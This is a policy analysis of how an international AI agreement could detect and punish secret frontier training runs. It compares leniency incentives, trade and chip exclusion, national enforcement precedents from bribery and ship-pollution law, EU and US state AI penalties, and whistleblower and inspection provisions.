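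The two largest AI powers may have little access to withhold from each other. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, notes that China has not approved any American models and that American companies officially do not serve Chinese users. Many Chinese researchers use American models through foreign intermediaries, but China has begun to discourage this. An American developer would therefore lose little if China excluded it. The United States is also moving towards restricting Chinese models. Unless an agreement reopened these markets, most of the penalty would have to come from the developer's home market or from third countries, including those LaForge and Orr want to bring together.

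### Whether enough countries would act together

In the table's first case, the developer confesses only if countries with more than 52 per cent of the coalition's market are prepared to exclude it. If a country with 30 per cent of the market left the coalition, exclusion from the remaining 70 per cent would still be costly enough to make the developer confess, but if a country with another 20 per cent followed, exclusion from the remaining 50 per cent would not.

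Trager and colleagues see a similar danger in their own plan. Requiring states to write trade bans into law would strengthen the agreement while it held, but the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade of exits. In a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could begin and use trade to draw in the rest. The first members would need to be large, because otherwise losing trade with them would not be a severe enough penalty to make developers seek leniency.

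Leniency needs even more agreement among countries than punishment does. In the same example, a violator would still have reason to confess if countries with up to 48 per cent of the market declined to punish it. But it would do better to stay silent if countries with more than about 15 per cent of the market kept it out after it confessed. However large the coalition's market became, this second limit would stay below 32 per cent, the developer's chance of being discovered if it said nothing.

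Aviation shows how hard such unity might be to achieve. Many governments treat the international standards as a minimum and add their own requirements. In 2015 Britain decided on its own to stop flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh after a charter plane bound for Russia crashed in the Sinai desert. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying advanced chips but probably not sufficient, since exporting states would still apply other tests. A member government could therefore close its market to a developer or cancel its chips on national security grounds, even after the AI body had granted that developer leniency.

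Exclusion also harms the countries that impose it. According to MacCarthy, Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding application Cursor use Chinese models, so an American ban on those models would disrupt American businesses. Shutting out one developer does less harm, because its customers can turn to others. Shutting out every developer in the United States would leave a coalition without many of the best models, so its members might not go through with it. Developers would probably take a threat to exclude a single firm more seriously than a threat to exclude every developer in its country.

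Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks middle powers waste their time seeking leverage over how AI is developed. He wants safety advocates there to work on making AI's use go well in their own countries instead. He accepts, however, that a large market can compel developers, and that they cannot feasibly build wholly separate products for it. This helps LaForge and Orr, because rules on entry to a big enough market would then shape what a developer builds everywhere. But a confession requires a much larger penalty than routine compliance does, so a developer might accept an audit to keep the Indian or European market and still refuse to confess to a violation on which its lead depended.

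Evidence from other fields suggests that trade penalties can influence states. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. They also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, though Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering itself has fallen. The pressure led governments to change their laws, which is quite different from getting companies to admit what they had hidden.

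### Models that anyone can download

A government can block a company's website or forbid businesses to pay for its services, but it has much less control over a model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are free to download. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using models already released this way, but they think preventing further large-scale training of those models is feasible.

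MacCarthy cites the industry analyst Paul Kedrosky's estimate that open Chinese models account for more than a third of companies' use of AI through OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. The estimate covers only that service's traffic, not the whole market. MacCarthy doubts that the United States could organise an effective worldwide boycott of these models. Other governments have seen it use export controls to switch off American models at short notice, and they will not want to depend on American models alone.

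A free model also weakens the penalty because its developer has less revenue to lose. The developer in the table that earns only $50 million a year from the coalition would keep quiet even if every member excluded it. Many of its users could keep using their copies.

MacCarthy suggests working through the companies that distribute models. The United States could require cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to host foreign open models only if the models had passed American safety tests. A coalition could do the same and have a violator's models removed from these services. Large companies would probably comply because they want reliable hosting and legal certainty, but people determined to misuse a model would look for a copy elsewhere.

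Exclusion enforced through hosting companies could still take some business away from a developer, but it would not undo the release of a dangerous model, so the body would have to obtain the confession before release. The body would also have little to offer a developer that could publish the weights, win users around the world and earn money in other ways.

This limit may weaken. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed, with access only for approved users. If China does this, the developers of those models would have to sell access through services that other governments could block.

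### What control of chips would add

Developers of free models need chips as much as other developers do, and few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 per cent of the supply chain's value.

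A handful of governments could therefore impose this penalty, while excluding a developer from most of its markets might take dozens. Taiwan would have to be among the handful, but its disputed status could keep it from joining an international body. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections.

Losing access to new chips would hurt a developer gradually. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, 25,000 of which wear out each year, while a rival of the same size doubles its stock annually. After two years, the developer would have 50,000 chips and its rival 400,000. That would be a severe penalty in a long race, but losing new chips would do little to a developer that expected to finish a forbidden model within months on the chips it already had.

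The ban would have to cover rented chips as well, or an excluded developer could turn to a cloud provider. One version of the plan by Trager and colleagues would deal with this by licensing large data centres. An operator that sold computing power to an unlicensed developer could lose its licence. An operator that had helped to hide a training run would therefore also have a reason to confess first, to protect its licence.

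Smuggling would weaken the penalty. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, warned that loose US controls would allow large-scale chip smuggling to continue, while tight ones would cut American companies off from major foreign markets. A government might therefore choose to protect its companies' chip sales rather than impose the penalty.

The larger difficulty is that cutting off chips would hurt some developers much more than others. It would work best against developers in countries that import all their chips and have no powerful allies. China is already under American export controls and is building its own supply chain, so its developers have less to lose from a further ban. O'Keefe concedes that his plan would be seriously weakened if China built that supply chain and stayed out of the plan.

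American developers would be hard to penalise without the American government's help. In theory, the allies that make chips and chipmaking machines could cut off supplies. Forethought, a research organisation, has discussed a bargain in which middle powers keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to its best AI. But allies that depend on American protection would hesitate to threaten a cutoff over one company's hidden training run.

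Scher and colleagues would bring both the United States and China into the agreement. Chinese developers could then buy chips that they cannot buy now, and losing that access could serve as a penalty. But each country would hold a veto over the technical body's decisions. If the body refused to approve a violator's chip orders, the violator's own government could overrule it.

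## The view that national enforcers must supply the penalties

An international AI body could leave punishment to the national prosecutors and regulators who can already impose it. States would agree on rules and write them into their own law. The body would inspect developers, hear confessions and collect evidence. When it found a violation, it would pass the evidence to a national enforcer, a step known as referral. Developers would confess for fear of a national penalty, as foreign cartel members did.

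Relying on national enforcers requires less of governments than giving the international body its own courts. Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which provides for international inspectors, leaves the punishment of researchers to national law. But the body could not make national enforcers pursue the cases it referred. Two treaties, on bribery and on pollution from ships, have relied on national enforcers for decades, and in both cases the United States imposed much of the punishment.

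### Who enforces the anti-bribery convention

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, oversees a convention, in force since 1999, that requires each party to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win business. A working group of the parties reviews how well each country enforces its law and publishes the results, which no country can veto. The group leaves it to national prosecutors to pursue firms.

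Those prosecutors have been much more active in some countries than in others. According to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026), criminal proceedings had led to sanctions against at least 752 people and 315 companies by the end of 2024. Sixteen of the 46 parties had reported no sanctions of any kind.

OECD (2022) figures show that by the end of 2021 the United States had sanctioned 155 of the 264 companies, more than the other 43 parties combined, although it accounted for only about 14 per cent of the parties' exports. France came next with 23, then Britain with 16. Germany had sanctioned the most individuals, 354 of the 687, but its total includes people whose cases prosecutors dropped after they met conditions such as paying money to a charity. Finnish courts had acquitted 18 people and four companies of foreign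 bribery and convicted nobody, so a country may prosecute and still impose no penalties.

Governments have a reason to go easy on their own exporters who win contracts with bribes, because the contracts bring money home while the harm falls mostly on another country. A government would face a similar temptation if one of its developers gained a lead in AI by breaking an agreement.

The American law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), also covers foreign companies whose shares trade on American exchanges. Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues (2026) note in *FCPA Enforcement* that a 2019 report for the French government accused the United States of using the Act to wage economic warfare, mainly against European companies. President Trump, by contrast, said in 2025 that the Act was hurting American companies.

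### The American pause of 2025

In February 2025 Trump ordered a pause in FCPA enforcement and a review of every existing case. The pause lasted 118 days, according to *A Year Later*, a Just Security article by a former US coordinator on global anti-corruption who opposed the pause. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Justice Department dropped about half of its open FCPA investigations and ended at least four deferred-prosecution agreements early. Under these agreements, prosecutors hold back charges while a company meets certain conditions. The department also dropped charges against two former executives of Cognizant, a technology company, just before their trial.

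The department has not published a count of the investigations it dropped. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration's Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025) traces the figure of about half to an unnamed source in one article and to senior officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. When the blog reported in September 2025, the Toyota investigation was the only one that anyone had publicly confirmed was closed.

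Enforcement resumed in June under guidelines that favoured cases involving criminal organisations, harm to American companies, national security or clear corrupt intent by individuals. In the second half of the year, prosecutors settled with two companies, charged a third and won both cases they took to trial, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which had brought civil cases under the same Act, brought none in 2025.

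US prosecutors had promised milder treatment to companies that reported their own bribery, and two of the three company cases they resolved in 2025 began with such reports from earlier years. This is encouraging for an AI body, because a company can pay a bribe without a rival's help, so a national enforcer can apparently draw confessions even where there is no cartel partner to fear. But according to the Just Security article, companies may now keep their compliance programmes and stop reporting what they find, because they see little risk that prosecutors would find it themselves. It is too early to tell whether companies have stopped reporting.

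A case could also take a long time to settle after a company confessed. Millicom, a telecommunications company, told prosecutors in 2015 about possible misconduct, and they closed the case in 2018 without taking action. But in November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Millicom and its Guatemalan subsidiary entered a deferred-prosecution agreement over payments made between 2012 and 2018.

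In the earlier worked example, a developer with a partner does not confess if it expects to escape the penalty half the time. A single policy change on the scale of the American review could therefore stop developers from confessing.

The law's five-year time limit reduces this problem slightly. Compliance officers cited in the Just Security article said a later administration could still prosecute bribes paid under Trump. An AI law could set an even longer limit, but a developer that expects to win or lose the race within two years may care little about being prosecuted in the sixth year.

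Britain, France and Switzerland have tried to fill the gap by agreeing to set up a joint anti-corruption task force. By the end of 2021 the three countries had sanctioned a total of 51 companies, a third of the American total.

### What flag states did with referrals

MARPOL, the main treaty against pollution from ships, comes closer to what an AI body would do, because it has a formal referral system. It limits what ships may discharge at sea. The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, must make sure the ship complies. A country that detects a violation must either act under its own law or refer the case to the flag state, which is supposed to report back promptly.

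Flag states mostly ignored the cases that the United States sent them. By June 1994 it had referred 365 reports of ships illegally dumping garbage, according to figures published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Flag states had not acknowledged 203 of the reports, had acknowledged another 84 without giving further information, and had imposed fines in 20, or 5.5 per cent. The other 58 included cases that led to warnings, cases that flag states investigated and dropped, and cases involving ships from countries outside the treaty.

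*Marine Pollution* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found much the same with cruise ships. It examined 17 cases referred between 1993 and 1995. The State Department had no record of the outcome in 11 of them. One flag state imposed a fine, another planned to survey the ship, and in the other four cases the flag states took no action, citing doubtful or insufficient evidence. The flag states may sometimes have been right, since it can be hard to prove where a ship was when it dumped something. But Coast Guard aircraft detected ten of the 17 incidents, and passengers reported the rest, sometimes with photographs or video.

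An official at the International Maritime Organization, which oversees the treaty, told GAO that the organization monitors the reports it receives but has no authority to follow up when a flag state sends none.

Referrals also broke down on the American side. The Coast Guard sent about 163 cases for referral from 1993 to 1995, involving all kinds of ships, but only three from 1996 to November 1999. Its officials could not fully explain the drop. GAO thought a reorganisation was partly to blame, because responsibility for referrals had been split up and headquarters had stopped keeping separate files on them.

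Even with perfect inspections, an AI body could fail to frighten any developer if its referrals rarely led to penalties. If penalties followed as rarely as they did in the garbage cases, the sanction needed to draw a confession in the worked example would rise from $312.5 million to about $5.7 billion.

In three of the 17 cruise-ship cases, the US Justice Department prosecuted the companies itself after the flag states took no known action, and it obtained penalties of between $75,000 and $1 million.

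### How American prosecutors reach foreign ships

The United States usually cannot prosecute a foreign ship for dumping oil on the high seas. But ships must keep an oil record book, and a crew that dumps oil illegally will normally leave the discharge out of it. Officers who show the false book to the Coast Guard in an American port commit an offence within American jurisdiction, so prosecutors can bring a case over the false statement, as the trade publication MarineLink explains.

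A knowing violation of the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships is a felony, and a court can award up to half of the fine to people whose information led to the conviction, according to PolicyRisk's *§1908 Penalties for Violations* (2026). Crew members are well placed to earn these rewards because they know whether engineers have fitted a "magic pipe", which carries oily waste past the treatment equipment and into the sea.

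The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which represents whistleblowers, reviewed 100 successful prosecutions under the US Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPS). Whistleblower Network News reports the results in *Whistleblower detection credited in 76 of last 100 APPS cases*. The cases brought in more than $270 million in sanctions, and 206 whistleblowers received over $33 million, an average of about $160,000 each. The Center for Public Integrity found that twelve crew members received $437,500 each in one case that cost the shipping company OSG $37 million. The law firm has an interest in promoting such rewards, and because it reviewed only successful cases, its figures cannot show how many tips failed to lead to a successful prosecution.

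The penalties fall on people as well as companies. By the end of fiscal year 2016, American courts had imposed more than $363 million in fines and 32 years of imprisonment for deliberate pollution from ships, according to Schuler's *Justice Department* (2017). The owners and operator of one Panamanian cargo ship also had to stay out of American waters for five years.

These prosecutions continue. In March 2021 a crew member on the *Gannet Bulker*, registered in the Marshall Islands, reported the ship to the Coast Guard through social media. The crew had pumped about 10,000 gallons of oily water into the sea off New Orleans. The chief engineer was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. In October 2025 a court fined the ship's Connecticut-based manager $1.75 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Eagle Ship Management, LLC, et al*. Two months earlier a court had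 fined V.Ships Norway $2 million after oily discharges were left out of another ship's oil record book.

Companies sometimes report themselves. GAO counted 87 confirmed illegal discharges by foreign cruise ships in American waters from 1993 to 1998, and the companies had reported 32 of them. About three-quarters of the 87 were accidents, often small spills during refuelling. US law requires ships to report oil spills immediately, and the fines for most were low, averaging $2,713 in the 54 cases that went to a Coast Guard hearing. Companies therefore had little reason to risk hiding a spill that people on the dock could see. A developer might report an accidental escape by one of its models for similar reasons and still conceal a deliberate violation.

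One active enforcer also catches only a small share of offenders. The environmental group SkyTruth (2020) notes that the United States convicted 23 companies in 2016, while an educational campaign against oil pollution estimated that 5,000 to 7,500 ships discharge untreated bilge water worldwide each year. The estimate comes from advocates, but most polluters would go unpunished even if the true number were much lower.

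### The penalties that exist against AI developers

The European Union has the heaviest fines written specifically for developers of advanced AI. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 101*, from the Commission's online guide to the Act, lists the grounds, which include breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information and refusing the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate.

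Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use these powers against any company that makes such a model available in the EU, wherever the company is based. For models that were already on the market before August 2025, it must wait until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets it keep a model off the market before a case is finished, if the case is urgent and there is initial evidence of a violation.

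American states set much lower penalties. New York's RAISE Act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). A developer can incur them by making certain false statements, failing to report an incident or breaking its own published safety framework. Legislators originally set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York reduced them and adopted California's definition of a large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law, SB 53, allows up to $1 million per violation.

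| | Maximum penalty | Developers it reaches | Prison | Reduction for self-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Any that offer a general-purpose model in the EU | No | Not among the listed factors |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Large developers of advanced models | No | None specified; amount depends on severity |
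| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Large developers of advanced models | No | None specified; amount depends on severity |

The European Commission must take account of commitments that a company makes to deal with a problem, so a company that confessed and offered a remedy might pay a smaller fine. That is far from the published promise of immunity that American companies wanted before many of them would confess to price-fixing.

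All three laws punish breaches of their own rules, so exceeding a training limit in an international agreement would not by itself break any of them. Some hidden training might still be illegal. The AI Act, for example, requires providers to notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but that duty might not cover a model the developer never meant to offer in Europe.

The European fine could be large enough to draw a confession in the worked example. A fine of 3 per cent of worldwide sales would exceed the $312.5 million needed if a developer with a partner had sales of more than $10.4 billion. A developer that had acted alone would need sales of more than about $22 billion. But if breaking the rules were worth $4 billion, even a developer with a partner would need sales of more than $420 billion for the maximum fine to make confession worthwhile. The EU's maximum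 fine for cartels is more than three times as high, at 10 per cent of turnover. The American state penalties are too small to affect the choice, since confessing in the example costs $100 million.

These laws are also too new to show what penalties a developer should expect. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state cannot have fined anyone under it yet. The Commission has had its powers for four months, and a company accused of a violation has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Brazilian cartel cases suggest that firms may not fear heavy fines until they have seen one imposed.

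### Washington and Beijing

The US has no comparable federal law. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and favours strict regulation, therefore expects a strong AI bill to fail unless opinion in Congress shifts much further. He thinks narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reports to Congress and protection for whistleblowers, might win enough votes from both parties. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that Trump has also authorised federal lawsuits against states whose AI laws the administration considers harmful to innovation. The modest state penalties may therefore not last.

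The federal government can still hurt a developer by other means, as it did in June when its directive led Anthropic to switch off two models. But a company can hardly judge whether to confess if the threat it faces is a sudden order with no published scale of penalties.

China regulates AI mainly when companies offer it to the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a secret training run, the violation an international agreement would most need to uncover.

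### Following one confession

Suppose that a developer in California and another in France secretly train a model above the limit in an AI agreement. If no country has written the limit into its law, nobody can punish them, and neither has a reason to confess to the international body. The agreement would therefore have to oblige its members to pass such a law, as the anti-bribery convention does for bribery.

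Suppose the EU has passed such a law and the Californian developer confesses. Inspectors confirm its account by checking it against power bills and computing logs. The body must then refer the case against the French developer. If member states vote on referrals, France might try to delay this one. If the staff decide, the case could still get lost, as some of the Coast Guard's cases apparently did. A fixed deadline for referrals would make both delay and loss less likely.

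The body could send the evidence to France, the accused developer's home state, but France might want to shield its own company. The body could instead send it to the European Commission, which may open a case under the AI Act but does not have to, and may give priority to other cases. If the Commission does nothing, the French developer keeps the model and the Californian developer has given up its lead for no benefit.

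If the Commission opens a case, it will need documents and witnesses as well as the confession. Under its July 2026 rules, the accused company's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the evidence on file, including business secrets. A company that volunteers documents accepts this. The lawyers and experts may not show the secrets to their client, but a developer might still hesitate to hand over records that describe how it trains its best models.

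The Commission must also decide what to do about the Californian developer, which took part in the violation. The body's promise of leniency would bind the Commission only if the EU had agreed to be bound. If the Commission fined both developers, the one that confessed would have given up its lead and also paid a fine.

The earlier inequality can include both the risk that the enforcer does nothing and the risk that it ignores the promise. Let a be the chance that the enforcer acts on a violation that the body refers, and w the chance that, when it acts, it punishes the developer that confessed. As before, d is the chance of discovery if the developer stays silent, S the sanction, B the gain from continuing and R the remaining exposure, here not counting this enforcer's sanction. The developer does better by confessing if:

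a × S × (d − w) > B + R

With the original numbers (S = 500, d = 0.32, B + R = 100), the developer can tolerate only a small risk of a broken promise:

| Chance that the enforcer acts | Highest risk of a broken promise at which the developer still confesses |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 62.5% or less | It stays silent even if the promise is certain |

A tougher enforcer can discourage confession. If a developer thinks the enforcer is more likely to punish it after a confession than anyone is to discover the violation (w greater than d), an enforcer that acts more often gives it a stronger reason to keep quiet.

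### Whether one large market is enough

The United States was able to break up worldwide cartels without waiting for other countries to enforce their own laws because the companies wanted American customers. The EU is the most likely to do the same for AI, because it is a large market with binding rules and can fine foreign developers or keep their models out.

The ship cases suggest how the EU could punish a violation outside its borders. It could require every developer that sells in the EU to declare all of its large training runs worldwide. A developer that had hidden a run abroad would then have to lie to the European Commission, which could punish the lie without claiming authority over the training. Article 101 already covers false answers to some of the Commission's requests for information. The EU could add leniency by waiving the fine for a developer that corrected its declaration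 before anyone else exposed the lie.

This would work only against developers that wanted to sell in Europe. A developer could stay out of the EU, as some cartels avoided American customers, or leave once its secret model was valuable enough. A Chinese company that sold mainly at home would have little to fear, and a government laboratory that sold nothing would have even less.

A single enforcer can also change its mind, as the United States did over bribery. A second enforcer would provide some protection against this. Suppose that two enforcers each have an independent, even chance of acting, and that the developer would pay the sanction of 500 only once. The chance that at least one acts is 75 per cent, which raises the expected penalty for silence from 80 to 120. That is more than the expected cost of confessing, which is 100, so the developer confesses. But the developer now needs both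 enforcers to keep the promise of leniency. If each, when it acts, has even a 5 per cent chance of punishing the developer anyway, the expected cost of confessing rises to about 125, and the developer stays silent.

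## The view that employees and inspections matter more than leniency

An AI body could look for violations without asking any company to confess. Engineers, data centre staff and suppliers often know what a developer is hiding, and inspectors can check what they report. This approach might work even for a body that has no penalties to waive, because an employee may come forward out of conscience, while a company needs a threat before it will confess.

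*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying a ban on certain kinds of AI research, but leniency for companies is not one of them. Scher, also the first author of the draft agreement for joint US-Chinese control of large training runs, thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to detect secret projects. Monitoring hardware may reveal little. He cites an estimate that about half of the technical advances behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

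### What the draft agreement offers informants

The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about a violation, including employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials. It would also protect relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. Governments would have to prevent dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, cancelled visas and other retaliation. Non-disclosure agreements and other contract terms would be void if they forbade such reports. The technical body would run confidential reporting channels that people could use anonymously. Member states would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents and safe transit.

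A state that mistreated a whistleblower would break the agreement. The agreement's executive council could then demand closer monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

Scher and colleagues wrote these provisions to fill a gap in nuclear inspections, where no international rules protect informants from retaliation by their own governments. As precedents for asylum, they cite a 1949 US law that let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 US law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from former Soviet and Baltic states. Existing refugee law may not cover people who report AI violations, so governments might have to amend or supplement it.

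Another clause could undermine the promise of confidentiality by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. The draft restricts disclosure of whistleblowers' identities, so the body would presumably remove names first. But if only six people knew about a training run, a detailed report on it could reveal who wrote it. An American or Chinese engineer might reasonably hesitate to send a report that would soon reach their own government.

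### Inspections at a day's notice

The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. A member state could request one, and if the executive council found the information credible and agreed, the host state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles as they left. Both the host state and the requesting state would have to approve the inspectors. No member could face more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

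A day is probably too short to remove thousands of chips without anyone noticing, but it is long enough to stop a training run and delete the files. Inspectors might find an undeclared data centre and still need an employee to tell them what it had been used for.

The council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so a state with a seat could protect its own sites unless the rules excluded it from the decision. Members of the chemical weapons treaty have a similar right to demand inspections, but Scher notes that none had used it by 2026. Governments may be reluctant to accuse one another so openly, or may fear that a rival will demand an inspection in return.

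*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats searches for hidden data centres as only a supplement to other methods, because inspectors must first know where to look. A state could build a data centre underground or underwater, or spread training across many small sites. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. Challenge inspections would be most useful for checking a tip from someone else.

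Other inspections would not need a tip. Scher suggests stationing auditors permanently at the developers most able to break the rules, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Developers would also keep records of their meetings, code changes and computing work, which inspectors could request. For suspected secret projects, Scher proposes search warrants approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country had accepted. He expects searches to find evidence because researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments.

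### How many people would know

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but are unsure how well they would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more confident that they would work. They rate whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible and estimate that each would take less than a year to set up. Most of the technical methods they examine, such as tamper-proof devices that monitor chips, would need years of research. A body created in a hurry might therefore have to rely on whistleblowers and interviews at first.

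The case for relying on people is that a large AI project needs many of them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a hidden data centre, such as builders, maintenance workers, chip suppliers and accountants.

However, a developer can keep most of these people from understanding what they are working on. An engineer might prepare data without knowing which model it was for. Baker and colleagues would therefore let employees see the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work. The engineer could then notice that a declaration was false without knowing what it concealed. Baker and colleagues accept that a determined state might still defeat this by choosing loyal people and telling everyone else very little.

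Surveillance is another obstacle. Encryption does not protect an employee whose computer is compromised or who types in front of a camera. Scher and Thiergart want reporting channels that would withstand intense state surveillance. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send employees to a nearby building secured by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same amount of time so that the employer could not tell who had talked. Two large suppliers, the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, each have around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to focus on those most likely to know something.

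These visits could also serve as interviews, in which employees who did not intend to report anything might contradict one another. Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the researcher's home state could oversee the conversation. This oversight might prevent mistreatment, but few people would accuse their government with one of its officials in the room. Scher and Thiergart prefer neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety.

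Automation could make all of this less useful, because a developer whose AI systems did most of the research would need fewer people to carry out a violation. Baker and colleagues expect that people would still manage companies and maintain data centres. They also mention requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but whoever removed it would know about the violation.

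### Thirty people who reported wrongdoing

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at who reports wrongdoing and what happens to them. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. For each, they used interviews, news reports and academic work to record the person's position, motives and treatment. Some of their results are ranges because they could not establish the facts in every case.

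| Finding | Share of the 30 whistleblowers |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their careers | 43–57% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Had taken part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, and it over-represents famous cases. The 87 per cent figure for moral objections therefore does not measure how likely employees with such objections are to speak up. Beri and Baker recorded what they could about colleagues who kept quiet, but they had no proper sample of silent employees to compare with the whistleblowers. The figure for anonymity is probably much too low, since someone who stays anonymous is less likely to become famous. Beri and Baker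 also suspect that stress affected some people's decisions. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American, so they offer little guidance on how a Chinese engineer would behave.

Beri and Baker cite a study that gives some outside support to the finding about moral motives. It covered people who reported pharmaceutical companies under a law that entitled them to a share of the money recovered. They said their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, although people who stand to gain from a lawsuit have reason to describe themselves this way.

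Timing matters more for an AI body than it did in many of these cases. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A year is fairly quick when a fraud lasts several years, but a developer could finish a forbidden training run within months.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, and more than 80 per cent eventually went outside it. A developer would therefore often hear from a worried employee before the AI body did. The developer could use that time to confess, correct the problem quietly or silence the employee.

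### Paying people to report

Beri and Baker recommend rewarding AI whistleblowers with a share of the penalty their information leads to. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays 10 to 30 per cent and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. Beri and Baker would consider a larger share for AI because an informant might give up an exceptionally well-paid career.

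The size of the penalty limits rewards of this kind. The SEC's percentages would yield between $50 million and $150 million on the worked example's $500 million sanction, but at most $300,000 on New York's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation. A reward of $300,000 might not persuade a senior AI researcher to risk unemployment. Even so, the developer's own fine can fund an employee's reward, so no second violator is needed.

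The 30 cases give little evidence on whether rewards work, because only four of the whistleblowers used a procedure that could have paid them. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report. The experiments had mixed results on whether money weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

Rewards would also bring in tips that lead nowhere. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Critics consider its staff of 30 to 50 far too small to sort through the tips, and a new AI body might have fewer staff. False accusations would do more damage if the body believed them, because the risk of wrongful punishment can keep states out of an agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can independently confirm the allegation.

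Governments might object to rewards even if the rewards worked. Scher and colleagues leave payment optional because a state could see it as paying its citizens to betray their country.

### Companies that race their own employees

American antitrust enforcers rely on both employees and companies to expose cartels. In a note for the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023), the US government argues that leniency works only if cartel members fear discovery by people they do not control, including suppliers, customers, current and former employees, and even employees' families and friends. Because any of these people could expose the cartel, trust between its members cannot guarantee that it will stay secret.

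The Antitrust Division's policy of immunity for individuals gives companies a reason to confess before their employees do. It can succeed even if very few individuals use it, because its main effect may be to get companies to confess. A law passed in December 2020 strengthened the policy by forbidding employers to retaliate against people who help with a criminal antitrust investigation.

Since 2022 the Division has required companies seeking leniency to report an offence promptly once the person with authority over their legal affairs learns of it. An employee's complaint to the legal department can therefore limit how long a company can wait before it loses its chance of leniency.

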